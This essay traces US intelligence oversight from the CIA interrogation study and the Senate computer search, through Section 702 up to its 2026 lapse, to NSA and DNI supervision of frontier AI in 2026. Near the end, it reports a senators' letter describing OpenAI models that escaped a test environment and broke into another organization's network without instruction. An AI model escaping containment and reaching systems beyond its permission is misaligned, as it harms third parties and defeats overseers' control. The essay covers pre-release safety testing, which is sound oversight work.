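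In April 2007 Hayden testified that Abu Zubaydah had stopped cooperating by June 2002 and that the CIA had therefore needed stronger methods. But according to the cables, his interrogators had recommended leaving him in isolation, partly so they could take a break. He spent 47 days alone, and they used those methods as soon as they came back. The CIA replied that Hayden's testimony "contained some inaccuracies" and that it should have prepared him better, but that nobody had intended to mislead. Hayden himself may well not have intended to. He became director in 2006, after all but two of the detainees had arrived, and Chambliss and colleagues note that he was the only director to brief every member of the committees.

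The CIA and the Republicans also defended the program's results. The committee had examined 20 of the successes the CIA cited most often and found fundamental errors in the agency's account of each one. The Republicans countered that Abu Zubaydah's answers under harsh questioning had helped lead to the capture of Ramzi bin al-Shibh, an al-Qaeda operative, in September 2002. They also found that the committee had overstated some of its own claims, and the committee softened at least two passages before publication.

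### The search of the committee's computers

In 2010 the Senate staff noticed that documents they had already seen were missing from their side of the network. Feinstein said the CIA had removed hundreds of pages, according to eWeek's *Feinstein Goes Public With CIA's Dirty Practices, Snowden Rolls Eyes*. By her account, the agency first denied removing them, then blamed contractors, and then said the White House had ordered the removal, which the White House denied.

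The staff also found drafts of an internal CIA study of the same records, known as the Panetta Review after Leon Panetta, then the agency's director. Feinstein said that they found it with a search tool the CIA had provided, and that it agreed with the committee on points the CIA disputed in its official response. The Intercept reported that the staff took a copy to a secure room in a Senate office building because the agency had already destroyed tapes and removed documents. Senator Mark Udall publicly mentioned the review in December 2013. The committee asked for the full version, and in early January the CIA refused, calling it part of the agency's private deliberations.

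On January 15, 2014, CIA director John Brennan told Feinstein and the committee's vice chairman, Saxby Chambliss, that his staff had searched the committee's computers at the Virginia building. In a later letter, which the CIA released, he wrote that the committee might have "improperly obtained and/or retained" sensitive documents. A CIA lawyer reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. The inspector general separately reported the CIA's own officers for possible violations of the federal hacking and wiretapping laws.

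Feinstein, who had usually defended the intelligence agencies, described the dispute in a Senate floor speech on March 11, printed as *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* (2014). She said the search might have violated the Constitution. Asked that day about claims that the CIA had hacked into Senate computers, Brennan said that "nothing could be further from the truth." He had told Feinstein about a search himself, so his denial depended on not counting that search as hacking.

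The inspector general, David Buckley, finished his investigation in July. He found that two CIA lawyers and three technicians had improperly gained access to the committee's files, or caused others to. Dilanian's *CIA director reverses himself on Senate spying* (2014) reports that the CIA's security office read some of the Senate staff's emails even after Brennan ordered a halt. Buckley also found that the criminal complaint against the Senate staff was based on wrong information. According to an account quoted in Emptywheel's *How CIA Criminalized a Senate Staffer Google Search* (2015), he found that the search tool had failed to enforce access limits since 2009, but found no evidence that the staff had deliberately exploited this before the CIA confronted them. One of them had reported a fault in the tool to the CIA in 2012.

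Brennan apologized to Feinstein and Chambliss. The Justice Department charged neither side. Brennan then appointed an accountability board of three CIA officers and two outsiders, chaired by former senator Evan Bayh. The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014) recommended no discipline for the five employees. The board thought they had reasonably investigated a possible security breach on a network that had no clear rules.

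The board's position had some basis, because the computers were part of a CIA network that the agency normally monitored. But the CIA had agreed not to look at the Senate's side of the network. Wyden (2014) noted in *Wyden Statement on CIA Search of Computers Used by Senate Intelligence Committee* that in a recent court case, the CIA's own lawyers had described the staff's work there as "the property of the Committee."

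### What changed

The most lasting result was a November 2015 law that limits the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual. Congress had voted for this limit in 2008, but President Bush vetoed the bill after the CIA argued that its techniques had stopped attacks. President Obama imposed the limit by executive order in January 2009, but Feinstein warned in her foreword to the study that a later president could cancel the order "with the stroke of a pen." The 2015 law makes an exception for ordinary law enforcement. It also requires the manual and any changes to it to be public, so the government can no longer set its interrogation rules in a secret opinion without breaking a statute.

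The full study, more than 6,700 pages long, is still classified. Feinstein sent copies to the White House and several agencies, hoping officials would learn from it. Richard Burr, one of the six dissenting Republicans, became chairman in January 2015 and asked for the copies back. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the public could not obtain the study under the Freedom of Information Act because it belonged to Congress. The Senate committee could ask for the study's release at any time, so the committee shares responsibility with the CIA for keeping it secret.

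The Justice Department never prosecuted the officials who designed, approved or ran the program, or those who destroyed the tapes.

### Whose records

The committee could reconstruct the interrogations in detail but not its own early briefings, because it had kept almost no notes of them. The only record of Graham's September 2002 briefing is a one-paragraph CIA memo. When Graham later asked the agency when it had briefed him, it gave four dates, and he said no briefing took place on two of them, according to Emptywheel's *Senator Bob Graham* (2009). According to another CIA memo, Roberts agreed in February 2003 to the destruction of the tapes. Roberts disputes this.

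CIA staff could also shape these records as they wrote them. Two days after the House committee's leaders heard about the techniques, a CIA lawyer edited the draft memo of the meeting to remove a sentence saying that the members had questioned whether the techniques were legal. Jose Rodriguez, the head of the CIA's Counterterrorism Center, approved of the new version, calling it "short and sweet." An investigator who later had only the final memo would have seen no sign that the members had raised the question.

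The CIA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, also relied on agency staff for information. The agency did not tell him about the program until a detainee had died, by which time it had held at least 22 people. Staff then gave him inaccurate information, which he repeated in an influential 2004 review that the CIA has never corrected.

Agency files can mislead even when nobody has altered them. The committee found no CIA record of anyone briefing Bush on the specific techniques before April 2006. Bush wrote in his 2010 memoir that he had looked at the list of techniques in 2002 and rejected two. If he remembered correctly, the files omitted one of the most important decisions in the program, and only interviews could have supplied it.

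Still, the CIA's files were the best evidence against it. Its officers had written frankly about Graham, Rockefeller and the tapes because they expected only colleagues to read their messages. An agency that expects outside readers may write less down. Feinstein's staff had far more documents than the Church Committee's staff, but no witnesses, while the Church Committee's staff had interviewed hundreds of people. In both investigations, the agencies selected the documents. Feinstein's staff knew about the Panetta Review only because a search tool turned up a document that the CIA says it never meant to share.

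## Section 702 and the state of the watchdogs, 2008 to 2026

Section 702 of FISA lets the NSA collect foreigners' messages inside the United States, and it has more formal safeguards than any of the earlier programs. Congress passed it openly in July 2008. The FISA court reviews its rules every year, Justice Department lawyers audit how the agencies use it, and it expires unless Congress renews it. Even so, the FBI repeatedly and improperly used it to search for Americans' communications. Section 702 expired in June 2026, but the NSA continued to collect messages.

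### How Americans' messages get in

Many foreigners use American email and cloud companies, so the NSA can often get their messages from a company in the United States. For foreigners abroad, Section 702 replaced FISA's individual court orders with one annual review. Each year the attorney general and the DNI submit certifications to the FISA court, describing the kinds of intelligence they want. They also submit rules for choosing targets, protecting information about Americans and searching the results. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the DNI's office lists four approved subjects: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drug trafficking.

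Once the court approves the rules, the agencies choose the targets themselves. Each must be a foreigner who is probably abroad and likely to have relevant intelligence. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 two years earlier. The court's individual orders covered only 606 targets in 2025.

The judges do sometimes reject applications. In February 2025 the court turned down the first one to collect intelligence on drug trafficking, because it wanted the NSA's and CIA's rules to state explicitly that information about an American had to be necessary to foreign intelligence, not merely related to it. The court approved a revised version seven weeks later.

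The agencies are not allowed to target Americans, but they do collect messages that Americans send to targets. They store what they collect and can later search it without a warrant for an American's name, phone number or email address. Agencies call this a "U.S. person query," and critics call it a "backdoor search." The FBI can search only messages from targets relevant to its own national security investigations, about 3 percent of the total in 2025.

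### What the FBI searched for

An FBI search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. Until 2024, agents could also look for evidence of ordinary crimes. In an April 2022 opinion made public 13 months later, the FISA court described how the FBI had ignored these limits, using the database improperly 278,000 times (McBrien, 2023). Agents had looked up crime victims, suspects in the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, and people arrested at protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

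The FBI's software let agents run many searches at once if the searches shared a justification. One search covered 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), agents also searched improperly for members of Congress, journalists and political commentators.

MINARET's analysts needed names in advance, but an agent searching a stored database can choose a name long after the NSA collected the messages. However, no court oversaw MINARET. Under Section 702, the government reported the FBI's violations to the FISA court, which kept renewing the program while the FBI tried to fix them.

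One of the FBI's most useful changes was to its software, which used to include Section 702 data in searches by default and now requires agents to select it. The FBI used 119,383 search terms associated with Americans in 2022, according to the government fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. The number fell to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

### The 2024 renewal

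Congress wrote many of the FBI's changes into law in April 2024, when it renewed Section 702 for two years. Before searching Section 702 data for an American, an agent must now write down the reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. The act also banned most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime.

The same act widened the range of businesses that must help the government. Section 702 already covered telephone and internet companies, and it now also covers "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that carries or stores communications, except for businesses such as hotels and restaurants. On its face, that could include a company that only maintains someone else's servers. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told Congress that the government could now compel help from a "dizzying range"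 of companies and organizations (Goitein 2026).

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), written by the board's staff, says the government assured the board that it had applied the new definition narrowly, as it had promised Congress. That promise protects less than a narrower law would, because a later administration could use the full definition without asking Congress.

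### Searches that nobody counted

The FBI's searches have clearly fallen, but nobody knows exactly how much. In August 2024 Justice Department lawyers discovered that the FBI had a "filtering" tool that could pick out Americans' messages. The FBI had not counted the searches made with it, recorded reasons for them or obtained the required approvals. It turned the tool off in early 2025.

The Brennan Center argues that the figures for 2024 are therefore incomplete. The best evidence that the reforms worked has the same problem. An audit found that 98.5 percent of the FBI's searches for Americans between April and November 2024 followed the rules, but the auditors could not check searches that the FBI had not recorded.

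The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes the tool more favorably, as a dropdown menu for narrowing a query. On this view, agents were only sorting the results of a search they had already made. But an agent who calls up a foreigner's messages and then selects those involving one American has still searched for that American, and the 2024 law was meant to ensure a record of such searches.

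On March 17, 2026, the FISA court approved the program for another year but found new problems. Its opinion is classified. According to press reports summarized by the Brennan Center, the FBI had been using a second, similar tool, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and the NSA and CIA had such tools too. The American Prospect (2026) reported that the court told the agencies to redesign the tools. In April, Senator Ron Wyden told the Senate that, according to the press, the administration was appealing instead of fixing the problems (Congressional Record 2026).

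Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wanted the opinion released before the Senate debated renewal. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), from Sen. Wyden's office, includes a letter in which they asked for its release within 15 days. The administration did not comply. On June 3 Wyden left a classified summary for senators in a secure room and urged them to read it before voting (Wyden 2026). Senators, but not the public, could therefore learn more about the opinion than most senators had known about the telephone records in 2011.

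Since 2024 the government has had 180 days to review each significant FISA court opinion for release. The review period for the court's order ended in mid-September, but the order was still unpublished in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the small news site anoni.net.

### What the program is worth, and the case for a warrant

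Section 702 has a much stronger record than the bulk telephone program. Information the NSA collected under it appeared in 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025. That figure measures how much officials rely on the program, but not what they would have missed without it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff credit it with helping to capture terrorists, stop cyberattacks and intercept drugs. They found that the NSA followed its rules for choosing targets more than 99.8 percent of the time.

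The main argument is over searches for Americans. The Brennan Center and its allies want agents to get a warrant, or an individual FISA order, before reading an American's messages. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes a terrorism case that supports their position. Agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a US permanent resident, at an airport in 2011 while he was on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists. The government did not reveal that some of its evidence came from Section 702 until he was already serving his sentence.

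A federal appeals court in New York ruled in 2019 that the government could collect Hasbajrami's messages to foreign targets without a warrant. But the court treated a later search of the database as a separate event that had to be reasonable in itself. It compared this to the rule for mobile phones, which police may seize during an arrest but may not search without a warrant.

In February 2025 the trial judge went further and held that such searches generally require a warrant. Foreign intelligence searches are exempt when getting a warrant would cause harmful delay, but the FBI had searched for information on Hasbajrami over many months and had plenty of time to ask for one. The judge still allowed the evidence because the agents had reasonably believed they were following the law. No other court had required a warrant for these searches, and the ruling was on appeal in March 2026.

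*Section 702*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the government does not need a warrant to read information it already lawfully holds. The FBI, for example, can get a suspect's tax returns from the tax authorities without a warrant. The FISA court has repeatedly taken the same view of Section 702. The comparison with tax returns is imperfect, though, because taxpayers know they are sending their returns to the government.

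Officials also object on practical grounds, because they often search for an American at the first sign of a threat, before they have enough evidence for a warrant. The number of searches could also be a problem. In 2025 the FISA court issued 278 individual orders based on probable cause, while the FBI alone used 7,413 search terms for Americans.

A warrant rule would probably require far fewer than 7,413 new orders. One person can account for ten search terms, and agents would need a warrant only if a search found messages they wanted to read. At least 786 of the terms were mainly meant to protect the person concerned, whom agents could often ask for permission. More than half of the terms concerned someone the FBI was already investigating, so it might already have evidence to show a judge. The rule would be hardest to apply in urgent cases and at the start of an investigation.

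### How the law expired

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. President Trump wanted Congress to renew it without changes, but members of both parties demanded more privacy protection. Congress postponed the deadline twice, first to April 30 and then to June 12.

Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a federal housing finance regulator and political loyalist, as acting DNI. The DNI helps write the rules that the FISA court reviews, and Democrats who had long supported Section 702 did not trust him with it. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, called the appointment "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old" and said Pulte could in theory search for information on Americans.

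On June 5 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against moving ahead with an extension. Seven Republicans joined the Democrats, and John Fetterman was the only Democrat to vote with the Republican leaders, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The Republicans' main objection was the lack of a warrant rule. On June 11 the House rejected a short extension, 218 to 198. Nineteen Republicans voted against it and seven Democrats voted for it, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

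Hours later Trump said he would nominate Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor in New York, as the permanent DNI. Section 702 expired the next day for the first time since it was enacted in 2008. Pulte led the office only briefly, and Clayton has since taken over.

In this case, Congress refused to renew a power that most of its leaders wanted to keep. But many Democrats objected more to Pulte than to the program. Most of the program's safeguards depend on officials who answer to the president, and those Democrats had accepted the safeguards in 2024, when the president was from their own party.

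### Collection without the law

The 2008 act provides for this situation by keeping any Section 702 order in force until its own expiration date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Because the FISA court approved a year of collection in March, the agencies can continue collecting until March 17, 2027. Companies must still comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. They also keep their protection from lawsuits.

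Before the vote, Himes had warned that no court had tested this arrangement. However, the FISA court had set a close precedent in 2008, when it ruled that it could still enforce orders issued under the Protect America Act, the predecessor of Section 702, after that law expired.

An expiration date is supposed to force Congress to decide, because the agencies lose a power if Congress does nothing. The clause delays that loss by up to a year. In 2026 the government got its new approval about five weeks before the original deadline, so the votes in June had no immediate effect on what the NSA could collect. Congress wrote the clause, so this was not an escape from oversight, and there are good reasons not to cut off intelligence on terrorists overnight. But the clause made refusing to renew the law a much weaker check. Members who voted no were voting to end the program nine months later, which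 gave its supporters that long to change the result.

After March 2027, the government would generally need a court order for each target. On June 6, before the law expired, Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chair the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies find other ways to monitor the same targets and, "if necessary," draft an executive order to fill the gap. An order that ignored FISA would repeat what President Bush did in 2001, this time at the suggestion of two of the agencies' overseers.

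Democrats won both houses in the November midterms, and supporters of Section 702 tried to restore it before the new Congress sits in January. The DNI, the attorney general and the CIA director wrote to Congress asking for renewal. Republican Senator Mike Rounds proposed adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Himes, who is in line to chair the House intelligence committee, said that waiting would produce "a very different 702" (quoted in Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). He was in effect asking Congress to act before his party's majority could rewrite the law.

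Wyden, by contrast, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* 2026). On November 12 a coalition of 27 groups urged congressional leaders to keep Section 702 out of the defense bill (Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* 2026). As of December 4, Congress had not restored the law.

### The watchdogs

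Much of the evidence that the FBI now follows the rules comes from the executive branch's own audits. Inspectors general and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board are supposed to provide a more independent check, but Trump weakened both in his first days back in office.

In January 2025, Trump removed PCLOB's three Democrats, leaving Beth Williams, a Republican, as its only member. In 2023 the three had recommended that searches for Americans require the FISA court's approval, and Williams had disagreed. Two of the three sued over their removal. In May 2025, Judge Reggie Walton, who had exposed the NSA's telephone record violations in 2009, ruled that the removals were illegal. He reasoned that the board could not do its job if presidents could fire its members at will. An appeals court suspended the ruling in July, and Williams was still the only member in April 2026.

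PCLOB lacked a quorum, so it could publish only a staff report on Section 702 that month. The full board had approved the project in December 2024. The staff supported the program and thought the reforms were working. Their report contained no dissent, unlike the board's 2014 report on telephone records, because the members who had wanted a stronger rule were no longer on the board.

Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general on January 24, 2025. One was Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general, who had held the same job at the NSA. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and Trump gave neither. He did not dismiss the Justice Department's inspector general, and that office reported in October 2025 that the FBI's widespread improper searches appeared to have stopped.

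Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because he could dismiss them again after giving proper notice.

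## The NSA and the intelligence director as supervisors of frontier AI in 2026

No public evidence shows that any US intelligence agency is running an AGI project. But in 2026, after weakening the agencies' own watchdogs, President Trump gave the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence leading roles in supervising the private companies that build frontier models. Officially, the government tests a model before release only if the company volunteers it. According to press reports from December, the NSA has also asked companies to stop some of their research, and the administration has turned down several unreleased models.

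### The executive order of June 2

In the spring of 2026 the AI company Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos could discover thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic delayed the model's public release and gave a preview to 150 cybersecurity defenders so they could start fixing the flaws, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, partly because hackers and foreign spies could use the same ability.

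*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computers. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."

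A developer can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. That period comes before the company's planned release to "other trusted partners," whom the government helps choose, so it may end well before the public can use the model. The order gives nobody the power to block a release, and it states that nothing in its testing section authorizes a mandatory license, clearance or permit for AI models.

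An earlier draft included a request for 90 days of access. Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing ceremony in May, saying he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

Companies have less choice about the NSA's assessment. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, pointed out that developers can refuse to hand over a model but cannot refuse the label, which the NSA assigns using a test they cannot see or contest. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate." The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that the secrecy could let the government widen or narrow its review without telling the public. Like most executive orders, this one creates no rights that a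 company could enforce in court.

### The Commerce Department's smaller part

In May 2026, several large technology companies agreed to let a civilian office, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine their models before release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that the center would assess cybersecurity, misuse and wider national security risks, and that officials were not blocking releases. The same month, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models.

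The order largely settled the matter in the NSA's favor. It requires the three lead agencies only to consult Commerce, through the standards institute that houses CAISI, and does not name CAISI itself. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings (U.S. Senate, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If the reports were right, the public lost an official source of information about frontier models' capabilities in the same month that the main testing process became classified.

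Commerce still had powers that did not depend on companies volunteering. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, it used what the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) calls "an infrequently used authority" against Anthropic. The Brennan Center describes the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of a newer model, Mythos 5. The reported reasons, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, were that unauthorized people had gained access to restricted models and that users could sometimes get around the safeguards in public ones. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* reports that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

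The ban showed that the order's language about licenses is narrower than it seems. It specifies only that the order's section on testing does not create a licensing requirement. The order does not change any agency's powers under other laws.

### The unpublished rules of August

On August 4, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to a detailed testing framework. The administration does not plan to publish it, Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

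Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from anonymous sources. It reportedly covers models that are closed (the developer keeps control of their weights), state of the art, and a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined what counts as state of the art or as a national security risk. Companies are to submit models that are almost ready for launch, and officials from several parts of the administration will review them.

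During the review, a model would reportedly stay in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses the model, and the company's own employees would have limited access. These controls would partly address companies' internal use of powerful models before release, a problem many earlier proposals ignored. But a company that submits a model only when it is nearly finished may already have been using it for months.

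The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These include the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American program could hardly have made Chinese companies take part. Smaller American developers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

Two critics who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable safety rules, said a rulebook that only technology companies can read does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about burdensome regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime." Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bipartisan bill to put a civilian agency in charge, argued that AI oversight should take place "where it can be seen and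 questioned."

### The memorandum and "all the models"

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on the government's own use of AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It directs military and intelligence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with AI companies and to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay." It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, revoked some of Biden's restrictions.

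The memorandum mostly favors buying or adapting commercial models, but agencies may develop their own if security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. It also calls for a plan to build secure, advanced AI computing facilities. An agency that wanted to build a frontier model could therefore cite this policy, though permission to develop AI technology falls far short of an AGI project.

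Under another provision, the NSA's AI Security Center is to help willing private laboratories guard their most advanced technology against theft. This may include sharing intelligence about threats, vetting employees and securing data centers. Proposals for a government AGI project usually include similar tasks.

The memorandum bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and makes agency heads responsible for compliance. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), said the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum also called for part of the policy to be set out in a classified annex within 90 days.

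In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He did not say which models the agency was using or whether any company had given it an unreleased one. Defense One noted that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through a company's service, run a copy on government computers, or receive one to test the security of classified networks.

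Kosiba added that humans would always have to "double-, triple-check" that the NSA's use of AI complied with the law. That may be hard. In 2009 the agency's director told the FISA court that no single person had understood the entire telephone records system.

### Clayton's task force

On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the DNI, in charge of a new federal task force on AI. Days earlier, company executives had visited the White House and signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would largely police itself. Trump named the task force the "Super Intelligence Force," after his preferred term for AI. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead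 a new federal* (2026), the task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The group's work goes far beyond intelligence. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organizations, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure. Two weeks later, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group was concentrating on using current law to make companies behave responsibly, and that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington.

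The Senate intelligence committee held Clayton's confirmation hearing in July, nearly three months before he got the AI job. The committee oversees him as head of the intelligence agencies, but it is less clear which committee should question him about consumer protection or the release of a commercial chatbot.

### The request to stop codebreaking research

In early December, reporters revealed that the NSA had been influencing the companies' research on encryption as well as preparing to test their models. Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and most other internet traffic.

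*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article (VandeHei, 2026), reports that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results.

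VandeHei could not tell whether all the companies had complied. In a Reuters report reprinted by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two anonymous sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google's had nearly stopped in November. On December 3, The New York Times had already linked the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic to the NSA.

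On November 30, the news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI had paused potential breakthroughs in cryptography, according to Reuters. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported that on December 2 the NSA publicly urged everyone to switch to newer forms of encryption because adversaries were already collecting data to decrypt later. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

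On December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newest government standards. They also said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely about "what to disclose and when." The White House promoted the statement along with one from Clayton. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements as a coordinated attempt to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings.

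The NSA may want more than a pause. According to the Reuters report in Geo News, the agency has shown the companies proposed rules that would require people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Other proposals would limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption and give the NSA a first look at any significant codebreaking result. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. A clearance requirement would be the strictest American control on cryptography since the 1990s, when officials tried and failed to restrict the use and export of strong encryption. One source said some foreign cryptographers could lose the right to see their own research.

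### Models reportedly rejected

The more serious claim in the Axios article is that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and writes that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models."

The evidence for the claim about secret rejections is much weaker than for the pauses, and as far as is publicly known, the claim still rests on Axios alone. VandeHei says he picked up information during a week in Washington and San Francisco, but he does not name or describe any source. The article does not identify the models or give dates, and it attributes the rejections to the administration without specifying the NSA. "Rejected" could mean anything from a legal order to an official's suggestion that a company improve its safeguards. Anthropic's models, which Commerce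 restricted in June, could be among those pulled back, but that restriction was public and VandeHei is describing something hidden.

If this account is accurate, the practice is very different from the published order, under which companies volunteer, the government examines a model for up to 30 days, and nobody needs permission to release anything. The pauses also fall outside the order, which covers testing models and does not mention limits on research. The government's actions are not necessarily illegal, because officials may ask a company for a favor without special authority. But a company that sells to the government, and has seen Commerce restrict a competitor's product, may not feel free to refuse.

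The telegraph companies in SHAMROCK also complied with a secret request from the same part of the government. They handed over customers' messages, which was probably a crime, while the AI companies only held back their own work. But in both cases, officials avoided having to ask Congress or a judge by asking the companies instead.

### Whether the NSA should have this role

The danger justifies some government involvement. Besides the encryption weaknesses, the senators' letter on access to AI models cites a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another organization's network without being instructed to. The senators criticized the administration's methods but wrote that the government "cannot be passive" as such abilities appear.

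VandeHei argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis, and calls the government's handling of the episode smart. The argument is strong for hacking and codebreaking, in which the NSA has decades of experience, but weaker for dangers outside its specialty, such as accidents or the misuse of AI in biology.

Some of the secrecy also makes sense. Announcing a weakness before anyone can fix it helps attackers, and publishing a hacking test's questions would make it easier for developers to train models to get a particular score. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called codebreaking a "huge national security issue" and agreed that the government should decide how companies conduct such research and who sees the results.

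However, the NSA has a conflict of interest. It protects American communications but also breaks codes, so if it gets the first look at a new weakness, it could exploit it before anyone else learns to defend against it. The December warning counts in the NSA's favor, because the agency told the public, sooner than the companies had expected, to stop using vulnerable encryption. But a rule that always gave the NSA the first look would leave it to decide each time whether to warn the public or exploit the weakness.

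The pause may not work for long. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, said foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. A short delay could still be worthwhile if banks and software companies used it to upgrade their encryption. But the pause was kept secret, so it gave them no reason to hurry, and most of them heard the warning only in December.

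The lack of rules is harder to defend than the secrecy of the tests. Companies have no published standard to meet and no known way to appeal, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat competing companies alike. The government could publish the standards and the procedure while keeping the test questions secret. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal to add independent assessments and public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

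There is no known report to Congress about the pauses or the rejected models, and neither the June order nor the memorandum requires one. The intelligence committees may have been told about the pauses in secret, since agencies must keep them informed of significant intelligence activities. But officials could argue that testing a commercial model, or asking a company to stop a project, is not an intelligence activity. When Budd wrote to the White House about CAISI in June, he was responding to reports, which suggests that at least some members learned of the new arrangements from outside the government.

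### Anthropic's attempt to limit use by contract

A company can also try to impose limits on the government. Anthropic did not allow the military to use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or for lethal weapons that operate without human control. According to *The Anthropic Dilemma*, an essay on a personal website, the Pentagon gave the company a deadline in February 2026 to drop these limits, and Anthropic refused.

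The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. In late August, Defense One reported that the dispute was continuing. But by then the NSA had obtained exceptions and was trying out a version of Mythos, according to a New York Times report cited by Defense One. The agency was using Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

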